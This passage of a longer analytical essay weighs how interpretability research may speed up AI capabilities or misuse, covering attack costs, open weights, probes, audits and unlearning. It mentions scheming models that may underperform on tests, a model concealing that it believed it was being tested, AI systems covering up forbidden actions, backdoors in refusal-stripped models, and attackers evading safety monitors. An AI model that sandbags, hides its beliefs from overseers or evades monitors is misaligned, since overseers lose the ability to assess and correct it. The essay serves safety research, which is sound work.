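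Counting attackers can also understate the effect, because people who could already pay can now attack more often. Someone with $10,000 can afford ten attacks at $1,000 or twenty at $500. If compute is the only cost and everyone spends their whole budget, halving the price when *a* = 2 quadruples the number of attacks, because existing attackers double theirs and newcomers match that doubled total. When *a* = 0.5, the number of attackers rises by only 41%, but the number of attacks still at least doubles. This calculation ignores the fact that attackers would eventually run short of easy targets.

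To estimate *a*, researchers would need to count the actors able to mount the same attack at two different prices:

*a* = ln(*N*₂/*N*₁) / ln(*c*₁/*c*₂)

If the cost fell to a quarter and the number of active groups rose from 200 to 400, *a* would be 0.5. Police records, insurance claims and sales in underground markets might provide these counts, but they would miss unidentified attackers and people who can afford an attack but don't carry one out. Estimating *a* would also require the price to change while safeguards and the model's abilities stayed the same, which rarely happens.

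Recent price differences suggest a rough upper limit on *a*. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. If compute were the only cost, the number of people able to pay would be 7 times higher for *a* = 0.5 and about 2,000 times higher for *a* = 2. An increase near 2,000-fold would be hard to miss, so *a* is probably well below 2 at these prices, unless compute is a small part of the cost or attackers have been slow to switch.

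The value of *a* must also fall once nearly everyone who wants a capability can afford it. AISI estimated that a full run through its simulated corporate network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cutting that to 60 cents would create few if any new attackers, though it would let existing ones run more attempts. Cost reductions matter more for capabilities that are still expensive, such as developing a new attack on a well-defended browser.

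### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Nobody can misuse a capability before it exists, and capabilities usually appear first at the frontier, so people who worry about misuse have some reason to worry about frontier advances too. The events of 2026 are a good test of how strong that reason is.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began tracking models in 2023. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted it to trusted defenders to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mythos Preview had already found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

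Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had built GLM-5.3 and would hold back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai released the weights later that month. Fasano and colleagues consider the model's ability to build complete attacks comparable to that of Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had a little under five months between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and about a tenth of that time came from Z.ai's delay.

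The frontier advance in April created the danger, but it also gave defenders a tool to prepare for it. Suppose defenders need nine months with a new model to repair the worst vulnerabilities, and attackers get a similar open-weight model after five. Users are then exposed for four months. A further finding that brings only the open-weight model forward by a month increases the exposure to five months. If the finding also doubles the number of attackers, the number of attackers multiplied by the months of exposure is 2.5 times what it would have been without the finding. If a finding brings both models forward by a month, the exposure still lasts four months but begins sooner.

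This example assumes that a few months matter a great deal, which some people doubt. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls writing a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. Lambert expected that more security incidents would have followed, but as an acceleration of existing trends. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, there was little public evidence that much had changed.

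A rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds the earlier view but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word. So far the trouble has mostly affected organisations that run large digital products. Lambert also takes the reports of strained emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working.

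This record does not show what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had spent almost five months using a model of similar strength to find and repair flaws. Limited harm in the autumn could mean that the capability was never very dangerous, or that the preparation worked. The October disclosures are just as hard to interpret, because defenders also raise the count when they find and report flaws.

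### Open weights and distillation

Even if falling costs and diffusion matter most for misuse, interpretability research may contribute little to either. Releasing model weights and distillation plainly contribute more. Releasing a model's weights gives its abilities to everyone with suitable hardware on the same day, and distillation lets trailing developers copy a stronger model's abilities without repeating all the research behind them.

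GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, may have benefited from distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic tasks while costing roughly half as much to run. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it was distilled from those two models, which Z.ai neither confirmed nor denied. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, rated the model lower, putting its overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It also found that the model's safeguards let users develop cyberattacks with its help and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. Even by CAISI's lower estimate, the release gave anyone who wanted them abilities that had been at the frontier half a year earlier.

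No interpretability finding on record comes close to that. The 20% cut in running costs from the earlier example would increase the number of attackers by 25% if *a* = 1 and compute were the only cost. The finding would account for the additional attackers only until other engineers found the same saving.

Someone who fears misuse can accept all of this and still worry, because open weights make a cost-reducing finding more harmful. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and sets the price, so attackers don't benefit from lower running costs unless the developer passes the saving on. Once the weights are public, the saving applies to every copy. A finding that lets 25% more groups use the model adds 10 groups if 40 could already use it, but 100 if the model's release had already raised the number to 400.

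Most attackers benefit from lower training costs only when a developer releases a model's weights. The efficient small models that Mertens and colleagues studied are therefore most worrying when their weights are open. Otherwise, people who fear misuse have more reason to examine findings that make a model cheaper to run or adapt, since attackers can use those directly.

### When cheaper and stronger models help defenders

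Falling costs also give more defenders access to advanced tools. Z.ai used this argument for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report the company's view that small security teams and open-source developers should have these tools, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them. *N* could equally be the number of volunteers who can afford to check their own code. When one of them fixes a flaw in shared software, every user benefits.

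Stronger models can also help defenders. Heim and Pilz suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them. These developers can also afford to run more copies. On this view, a frontier advance may reduce misuse if defenders get the new model first and can act on the vulnerabilities they find with it.

The Firefox experiment shows how defenders can fail to act in time. GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users, and its fastest successful attack took 12 hours. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired after Epoch AI reported it. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, but this may not be fast enough. Defenders who use AI to find and fix more flaws also publish more fixes for attackers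 to learn from, and a cheaper model does not by itself shorten the wait for an update.

The same researchers spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser and failed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall, and success against one browser and failure against another are not enough to settle the question.

Biology may be harder to defend than software, because software companies can release a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Heim and Pilz think biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, so even defenders with better models would struggle. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* warns that biological design tools could help sophisticated actors make pathogens more dangerous. It cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of AI experts had substantial or extreme concern that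 AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. However, AI experts may know little about what it takes to build a biological weapon.

Some biological capabilities might have no critical period. Heim and Pilz point out that specialised models, such as those that predict how viral proteins interact with a host, may need little compute to train. A small group could then build one as early as a large company. Falling costs would matter little for such a model because training it is already cheap.

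### Findings that weaken safeguards

Interpretability can also make misuse easier without making a model stronger or cheaper to run. People have used knowledge of how open-weight models refuse requests to weaken that refusal. This reduces the effort an attacker needs to reach the model's existing abilities, so someone who fears misuse would want to count it separately from capability spillover in the sense used so far.

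For current open-weight models, the added harm is probably small because simpler methods already existed. AISI says that people can remove these models' safeguards quickly and cheaply, and that even training designed to resist tampering often fails within minutes. If an attacker can already get past the safeguards for a few dollars, a more elegant method saves only those few dollars, so an attack that takes $1,000 of compute still costs about as much as before.

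Better safeguards would weaken this reply. AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI found that removing harmful text from a model's training data was over ten times as effective at resisting later tampering as adding defences after training. According to Barez and colleagues, models of 6.9 billion parameters trained this way stayed resistant even after further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats. Such a model lacks dangerous knowledge, so an attacker has less to unlock, though the model might still look the knowledge up online. AISI lists the mechanisms behind this kind of ignorance as an open problem. Interpretability researchers who studied them could help strengthen the defence, but could also reveal where it fails, and an attacker might then have no simple substitute for their findings.

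Attackers may also lack simpler methods against hosted models, because users cannot alter the weights. A developer might monitor such a model for internal features that signal a dangerous request, but Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who learn which features matter may write requests that avoid activating them. The harm from publishing an explanation of the monitor depends on how much the monitor relies on secrecy. Publication helps attackers little if the monitor still catches those who know exactly how it works, which Barez and colleagues recommend testing before deployment.

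Barez and colleagues do not think any of this justifies restricting interpretability research. They argue that open work lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. That is a good reason to keep studying safeguards, but it doesn't address findings that make a dangerous model cheaper to run.

### When frontier advances matter for misuse

People who fear misuse have good reason to give most weight to falling costs when the capability already exists, attackers are short of money, and defenders can still use the critical period. Even then, they should care about the frontier if followers get their abilities by copying the leaders. Suppose open-weight models stay about five months behind because their developers distil each new closed model. If an advance makes the next closed model arrive a month earlier, the open model that copies it also arrives a month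 earlier. Defenders still have five months with the closed model, but they lose a month for work that does not depend on it, such as replacing a hospital's old computers.

The frontier also matters more when there is no gap between the leader and everyone else, for example if a leading developer released its best model's weights or a thief stole them. It matters more, too, when attack is much easier than defence. If no amount of preparation would help, delay is useful only because attackers get the capability later, so advancing the frontier by a month may be as bad as speeding up diffusion by a month.

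Rich attackers are a further exception in fields where more capability keeps adding value, and Fogelson and colleagues expect there to be some. A fraudster may only need a model that writes convincing messages, and an old, cheap one will do. But a government attacking a network that another government defends with the newest AI needs a better model than its opponent's. It can afford one, so lower costs would change little for it, while an advance at the frontier could decide whether the attack succeeds.

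## Which interpretability projects each concern favours

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, thinks that work too risky to publish is often best not done. On both views, a team should consider spillover at the start of a project, when it can still pick another topic. By the end, colleagues know the result, and if the team works at an AI company, the company's engineers may already be using it.

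A team that accepts this has to judge a project before knowing the results, and its judgment will depend partly on whether the team mainly fears loss of control or misuse.

### A score with two weights

Suppose a project has safety benefit *B*. It makes frontier capabilities arrive *x* months sooner and makes existing capabilities spread *y* months sooner. Then

score = *B* − *ux* − *vy*

The weight *u* is the safety benefit a person would want in return for each month of *x*, and *v* is the benefit they would want for each month of *y*. Someone who mainly fears loss of control has a high *u*, and someone who mainly fears misuse has a high *v*.

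The numbers in this table are invented. One project produces an insight into why some architectures work better than others, and the other produces a way to compress models.

| Project | *B* | *x* | *y* | Score if *u* = 2, *v* = 0.2 | Score if *u* = 0.2, *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture insight | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.64 | 0.44 |
| Compression insight | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.02 |

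For the architecture insight, the person who fears loss of control calculates 1 − 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.64 and drops the project, while the person who fears misuse gets 0.44 and goes ahead. They also disagree about compression, but there the person who fears misuse drops the project and the other goes ahead. A shift of 0.8 months is plausible, since a training method about 18% more efficient would produce it at the growth rates used earlier for a leading developer.

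Because the two benefits are equal, the ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights. Architecture ranks lower than compression when 0.8*u* + 0.2*v* is greater than 0.1*u* + 1.5*v*, that is, when *u* is more than 1.86 times *v*. A person who weights both kinds of month equally would rank compression lower, since in this example it shifts more months in total.

The threat model matters less when a project's safety benefit is large. The person who fears misuse would accept even the compression project if its benefit were above 3.02, and the person who fears loss of control would accept the architecture project if its benefit were above 1.64. So the two will disagree mostly about projects with modest safety benefits.

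The formula also treats every month of diffusion as equally bad, whatever happens at the frontier. Someone who cares mainly about the critical period would look at *y* − *x* instead. The architecture insight lengthens that period by 0.6 months, and the compression insight shortens it by 1.4 months. For them, *u* could be negative if defenders got the new model first.

### Six kinds of project

The next table applies the same reasoning to real kinds of research. Its misuse column is again mostly an inference from work on AI governance.

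| Kind of project | For someone who fears loss of control | For someone who fears misuse | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture science: why some designs work better | Least attractive, because leading developers can build the lesson into their next model | Acceptable if the leaders' models stay closed and followers are slow to copy them | No |
| Compression: which parts of a model it can do without | Often acceptable, unless leaders use the saving for more experiments or more agents | Least attractive, because anyone can apply it to weights they have downloaded | No |
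| Cheap elicitation: drawing out abilities that a model already has | Useful for finding abilities that a model conceals, but it may also strengthen the leaders' models | Useful for testing a model before its weights come out, but attackers can use the same method afterwards | Partly: both want the tests, and both have reason to worry about the method |
| Monitoring by probes | Attractive as a cheap way to notice deception or sabotage | Attractive for hosted models, though it does nothing once users run the model themselves | Yes |
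| Auditing for hidden aims | Most attractive, since it addresses the danger directly | Fairly attractive, because someone may have planted harmful behaviour in a model that others download | Yes |
| Study of safeguards and unlearning | Fairly attractive, with little effect on the frontier | Most attractive, though the findings may help attackers too | Yes, on doing the work |

When the two people agree here, the benefit is probably large enough, and both shifts small enough, that the weights don't matter much. The project may still have spillover. With invented values of *B* = 1 and *x* = *y* = 0.05, the score is 0.89 for both people.

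*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, a forum post that borrows from biosecurity, gives some reasons to expect this pattern. Researchers who create a dangerous virus to study defences add a threat even if no working vaccine results. Better ventilation or a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without adding a threat. The post argues that most interpretability resembles ventilation. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, people can respond immediately, for instance by turning the model off, but using the same information to build a better model takes further work. Understanding a model is also probably necessary for checking what it has really learned, but not for improving it.

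This argument fits probes and audits well. It fits compression badly, because someone who knows which parts of a model can be removed has already done most of the work of making it cheaper to run. Elicitation is closer to the virus research, since testers have to bring out a dangerous ability to measure it.

The post argues that general tools will probably favour defenders, but that a deep understanding of one specific phenomenon might give them almost no advantage. Its example is Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule much later. Someone who understood this might find a way to make models learn faster. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the frontier, and that any effect on capabilities would be indirect and very hard to model. The post's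 author also thought the work did much more good than harm. So two people who share a concern about accelerating AI can disagree about how dangerous a topic is while agreeing that it is worth studying.

Elicitation is the hardest of the six to place. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers want methods that work on uncooperative models, because a scheming model might deliberately do badly on a test. Its developers would then underestimate its abilities and choose safeguards that are too weak. But the same researchers describe a study they supervised that compared models before and after reasoning training. The differences were concentrated in a few habits, such as going back to correct a mistake. The untrained models could already do these things when prompted but were poor at judging when to do them. This makes it more plausible that steering could cheaply replace some of that training,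 which would mainly benefit people with older open-weight models.

### Probes and audits

A probe takes little compute because it reads activations that the model has already computed. Developers can use it to choose which answers get a slower, more careful check. If that check takes as much compute as producing the answer, checking every answer doubles the total compute, but checking only the 2% that a probe selects raises it by about 2%.

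Google DeepMind's researchers want probes for scheming and sabotage, and think better probes could also help prevent catastrophic misuse. They say that practising on the misuse of current models has taught them useful lessons about monitoring. Probes are probably the clearest case of one tool serving both concerns, since a developer needs much the same system to detect a user asking for a weapon and a model planning to disable its monitor. But the training examples differ, and examples of real deception by a model are much harder to collect than harmful requests.

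Some detectors need no examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons based on the text that activates them and what they contribute to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company facing a new kind of misuse could start with neurons and train a classifier once it had collected enough cases.

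Research on probes can also improve capabilities, since developers could use probes in training. People who fear loss of control may not mind much, because developers could instead use ordinary training on better data, which Google DeepMind's researchers call an extremely strong alternative.

Auditors try to find out what a model has learned to do without being sure what to look for. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons help with this, in work for an Anthropic fellowship programme. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the test in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). It used 68 small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, did not know what the models had been trained to do. It examined each of the 58 models with a hidden behaviour three times with each of three sets of tools.

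| What the auditor could use | Correct verdicts on the 58 models |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus pushing the model along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the test prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in an answer, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The test was easier than real life in one way, because the researchers knew the right answers. The judge, again Claude Opus 5.5, graded the verdicts against a description of the training, which nobody has for an aim that a model picked up by accident.

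Anthropic used another auditing tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. During the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

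Someone who fears misuse has a separate reason to want audits. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have names indicating that somebody has removed their refusals. Individuals uploaded most of these, and a few have had millions of downloads. Any uploader could have added a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A steering direction taken from earlier work on probes did no better than random directions. One built from the trigger did better, but an ordinary user would not know the trigger. The neuron audit helps with finding a planted behaviour, but removing it is evidently a different problem.

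### Whether unlearning removes dangerous knowledge

Currently, developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If interpretability let them block jailbreaks systematically, as Amodei hopes, it would protect hosted models. Developers of open-weight models would prefer that the models not contain the dangerous knowledge at all. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget that knowledge.

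Most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. On WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, instead of asking it for a letter. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 unlearned models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

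The models hid the knowledge in different ways. In some, text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's later calculations. Others seemed to reach the right answer partway through and suppress it just before the output. When the researchers returned a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state in several models, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

Other evidence supports this. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it had supposedly forgotten restored its accuracy on others, which could not be deduced from the first set, to 88% of the original level. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

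Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They held some of the features found by a sparse autoencoder at fixed values under certain conditions, which made a model worse at harmful questions while it stayed good at harmless ones. But the intervention works while the model is running, so someone with the weights could presumably leave it out, as they can with a content filter. It looks more useful for a hosted model.

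Clean removal may be difficult because models reuse their parts. Anthropic's companion study on neurons found a neuron in an open-weight Llama model that responds to questions about both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and who wrote the fourth gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Deleting it would damage some knowledge of both religion and hacking. For 15 of the 18 facts the researchers tested, erasing a single fact meant removing between 44 and 273 neurons.

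A person who fears misuse should value this research highly, even though attackers can also learn from it that the knowledge is still there. Otherwise, a developer who trusted the low test scores might release the weights of a model that could still help with hacking. A person who fears loss of control has a weaker but real interest, because the same study shows how badly a test score can underestimate what a model knows. Neither has much reason to fear the spillover. An explanation of how a model conceals facts does not obviously make any model stronger, and the only work it saves is an attacker's effort to recover the knowledge by other means.

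### What research groups have chosen

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, explains that the team now works directly on problems whose solutions would help advanced AI go well. It chooses problems where it has an advantage over other researchers and measures progress on practical tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its prediction that probes built on them would handle unfamiliar text better was mostly wrong, and using the autoencoders for unlearning also gave poor results.

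The new agenda includes monitoring, auditing and investigating bad behaviour, so it consists largely of projects on which both concerns agree. The team says it is highly concerned about existential risks from advanced AI, but its agenda does not rule out projects with capability spillover. The team also welcomes applied work used in real products, and it particularly likes safety work but does not require it, so a method that made a product faster would qualify. People who fear loss of control and people who fear misuse would each want to examine such a project more closely, for different reasons.

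Lindsey (2026) reports a similar move by Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. The team used to concentrate on a long-term programme to understand models fully, and now gives more attention to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misalignment that models do not put into words, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and do basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason for the change is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. Another is that people have had to investigate a run of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

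These reasons mostly concern misalignment, but they are not a ranking of threat models. Lindsey explains what safety work needs from interpretability, not how much harm a leaked efficiency gain would do. Other people at Anthropic work on misuse, and Shone and Dunlap's research on unlearning came out of an Anthropic programme and appeared ten days before Lindsey's update. Neither company's agenda shows that its researchers chose safer topics to avoid spillover, since they may simply have found the work more useful.

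The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has a rule about spillover: researchers should not try to make models safer by improving their general capabilities. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so a team can be tempted to raise many safety scores just by making its model better at everything, and then call the result safety research.

The rule would exclude most architecture science, since the main effect of a better design is a more capable model, and it would permit most probes and audits. How it applies to compression depends on whether a more efficient version of an existing ability counts as a gain in general capabilities. If only new or stronger abilities count, the rule suits someone who fears loss of control but does not address the main worry about misuse. If efficiency counts as well, it addresses both concerns. The rule is also stricter than the score, because someone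 who fears misuse would give the invented example of an architecture insight a positive score and go ahead.

One advantage of a rule over a score is that a team cannot evade it as easily by raising its estimate of *B*.

### How much the score can bear

The score is only as reliable as its forecasts. For the architecture insight, with *u* = 2 and *v* = 0.2, the score changes sign when *x* is 0.48 months, or about two weeks. The project scores 0.56 if the true shift is 0.2 months and −2.04 if it is 1.5 months. Nobody can predict the effect of an unwritten paper on the whole AI industry to within two weeks. Lucius, the researcher who compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, doubts that anyone can tell in advance which insights will help safety more than capabilities, and thinks people may find out only years after publication.

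Others think ignorance of this kind is a reason to worry less. In the same online debate, one participant argued that improving training performance is hard and many people are trying, so a project with another aim is unlikely to do it by accident. Someone replied that physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't trying to build weapons either. The first argument seems right for ordinary projects, and the modest record of past spillover supports it, but it gives little reassurance about the rare project that makes a major discovery.

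Those rare projects may account for most of the harm. If 99 out of 100 projects bring the frontier forward by 0.01 months each and one brings it forward by 6 months, that one causes 86% of the total shift. A team that scored each project by the average, 0.07 months, would approve all of them, and it would be nearly right if it could not tell them apart. At *u* = 2, the average project loses 0.14 points and the exceptional one loses 12. Scoring projects again when results come in is therefore more valuable than scoring them at the start, especially if an experiment meant to explain a model unexpectedly makes it better or cheaper.

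Benefits are probably just as uneven, which is a problem for anyone who picks only safe-looking topics. A critic of Google DeepMind's change of direction objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted what people would do with mechanics. If so, a low estimate of *B* for basic research is unreliable. But another participant pointed out that such curiosity also helped create the present danger from AI. Because unplanned discoveries can bring large benefits or large harms, the objection is a better reason to doubt the forecasts than to prefer basic research.

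Beliefs about timing can change the score more than the threat model does. Suppose a person who fears loss of control thinks a month matters in proportion to the time left, so that

*u* = 24/*T*

where *T* is the number of months until dangerous systems arrive. If *T* is 12, *u* is 2, as in the example. If *T* is 156, which is thirteen years, *u* falls to 0.15. With *v* still at 0.2, the architecture insight now scores 0.84 and the compression insight 0.68. The person still fears the same outcome for the same reasons, but now accepts both projects and slightly prefers the one that they rejected before.

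The benefit also depends on timing, because a plan to understand models completely may need many years and is worth little if dangerous systems arrive first. Suppose an agenda will produce results at the start of 2029 and is useless if an intelligence explosion comes sooner. It keeps about 80% of its value given Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion by then, but less than half given Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50%. Someone with Kokotajlo's view has good reason to prefer work that helps within 6 to 18 months, whichever danger they fear most.

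For misuse, research has to help within the critical period. If a capability will reach open-weight models in five months, few projects can do so. A cost reduction also matters less once a capability is cheap, so two people who fear misuse could score the same compression project very differently if one is thinking of convincing scam messages and the other of attacks on a well-defended browser.

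## What to publish, when and to whom

Once a project has produced a result, the team can still choose who reads about it and when. In 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a policy for this choice, which they called differential publishing. Interpretability researchers would publish most of their work widely, but would at first show work with high potential to advance capabilities only to a few people and organisations they trust. Hobbhahn and Chan took up the subject partly because of H3, the language-model design that drew on research into induction heads.

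### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan favour publishing by default. Alignment is probably too hard for a few people to solve, and researchers cannot build on work they cannot see. Newcomers and people without connections rarely get into the private circles where unpublished work is shared. Papers help researchers find jobs and organisations find funding, and they draw outsiders into the field. Researchers also check their findings more carefully when they expect others to read them, and readers find mistakes.

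Ways of publishing research differ in how many people they reach and who those people are. The smallest audience Hobbhahn and Chan consider is a few colleagues who share a private document. A post on a forum such as LessWrong reaches more people, an unusually large share of whom care about alignment. Academics will not recognise anything less formal than a public preprint as research, and a conference paper has the largest and most mixed readership. Social media can change this order. Nanda's work on grokking spread widely among academics after a thread about it went viral.

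They advise choosing the audience by comparing how much a result helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities. They would be most careful with basic insights into how networks work, because these can lead to new architectures or training methods. They worry less about probes, and hardly at all about another example of a known kind of mechanism. They suggest that researchers who are unsure ask someone more senior, and that beginners not worry much about a first project.

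They advise caution by default because nobody can take back a publication. They also warn against trusting a good track record, since a team that has published five minor papers without doing harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

Publication can also do harm without making any model more capable. If developers know exactly how a test for deception works, they can train a model until it passes, even if it is still deceptive. Future models may also read about the test. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist published methods of analysis. People who fear loss of control therefore have reason to keep some tests private, even when publishing them would cause no capability spillover.

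### Arguments for more openness and for less

Hobbhahn and Chan asked other researchers for their views, and some wanted fewer restrictions. One, who signed only as Richard, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all of this work. Nanda wants a large and thriving field and has called significant barriers to sharing toxic to it, but he would still ask whether a result directly helps people improve models without helping anyone understand them. Casper pointed out that many methods for making a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, and thought publishing those might be especially important.

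An academic in the online debate that followed added that university researchers will publish something regardless, and that many would write about capabilities if they did not write about interpretability. That is a good argument against a general ban, but it does not help a team decide whether to publish a worrying result it already has.

Soares would restrict more. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he endorses a network of people from different organisations who promise not to use their understanding to advance the capabilities frontier, and who share their findings freely with one another. He admits that less sharing slows research. He also thinks it is much more urgent for people doing direct capabilities research to stop publishing it. Lucius would set up the network's vetting and confidentiality agreements early, even if some relied on honour instead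 of law, because the field might otherwise have to do this when time is shortest.

Such a promise would be hard to enforce. A member who learns a better way to train models still knows it after moving to another job. One participant in the debate asked how sharing within a trusted cluster would work across organisations, and whether anyone had tried it. The advocate who replied had no example and mostly meant keeping work inside one research group. Someone else, commenting on Soares's post, argued that the people who hold back are those who worry about alignment, so the fastest progress may come from people who expect capable models to turn out aligned by themselves.

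The commenter on that post who would accept a six-month speedup in capabilities in exchange for good tools thought people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as theory. If the field depends on one big insight, a small group can keep it private without much loss. But interpretability researchers also make tools, and tools improve through use. Cars and guns went through many small changes, and the deep-learning software PyTorch improved because thousands of people complained, contributed code and corrected its documentation.

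Small improvements compound. If each one makes a tool 10% better, twenty of them make it 6.7 times as good (1.1^20), while a closed group that finds only five of the twenty makes it 1.6 times as good. This is a strong argument for releasing general tools, but a team that does so can still withhold a particular result it obtained with them. Withholding results doesn't help when the tool itself does the dangerous part, as a program that automatically found and removed useless parameters would.

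### Which readers to worry about

The people who might exploit a finding fall into different groups depending on whether the concern is misalignment or misuse, but most of this debate treats them all as "capabilities researchers".

On the loss-of-control view, the leading developers are the readers to worry about, because only they can turn a finding into a model stronger than any that exists. They could also apply it to unreleased models that few outsiders can examine. Some of their own staff are uneasy about the models they already have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between AI's power and people's control over it is widening dangerously fast.

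On the misuse view, the leading developers are among the safest readers, because they already have better models than attackers do and can repair the safeguards on those models. The concern is the many other readers: small criminal groups, individuals with downloaded weights, and companies that will build the finding into their next open-weight model. This view is again an inference from writing about the release of models, and interpretability researchers have not argued for it themselves.

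Some outsiders can get around secrecy more easily than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of a dangerous AI system and separates sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic ones and defenders. Withholding the system delays only those who have no other way to get something equivalent. A state agency may steal it, copy it or build its own, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have to wait. Secrecy can therefore delay defenders longer than the most dangerous attackers, though it may still be worthwhile because it stops opportunists. The same probably holds for an interpretability finding. An intelligence service could employ researchers to rediscover it, but a small ransomware gang probably could not.

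People who fear misuse see showing a result to the leading developers first as a sensible precaution, while people who fear loss of control see it as a leak. As a compromise, a commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* suggested sharing some of the riskiest findings only with the alignment teams inside those companies and a group of outside researchers, none of whom would pass them on to people working on capabilities. How well this works depends on how well a company can keep the findings from its own engineers.

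Researchers who work for a leading developer have even less choice, because their employer can learn of a finding whether or not they publish it. In the online debate, one critic guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team is under substantial pressure to help the rest of the company with capabilities. Another participant expected the team to choose its research directions almost freely. Neither had direct evidence. Even a team with complete freedom probably talks to the people who train models.

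Suppose such a team finds a way to double training efficiency, and its employer leads the field. At the growth rates used earlier, the company reaches its next capability level 3.3 months sooner even if the team withholds the paper. Secrecy only widens the company's lead, which helps if the company uses the extra time for safety work. If the employer is instead six months behind the leader, secrecy keeps the finding from speeding up the frontier, because the employer gains 3.3 months but still trails the leader.

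For someone who fears misuse, secrecy works well because only the company can use the finding, unless outsiders steal it. Theft is a real possibility, given Christiano's account of recent intrusions. An employed researcher who fears misuse can therefore still do a great deal at the time of publication, while one who fears loss of control has more influence earlier, when choosing the project.

### What a delay buys

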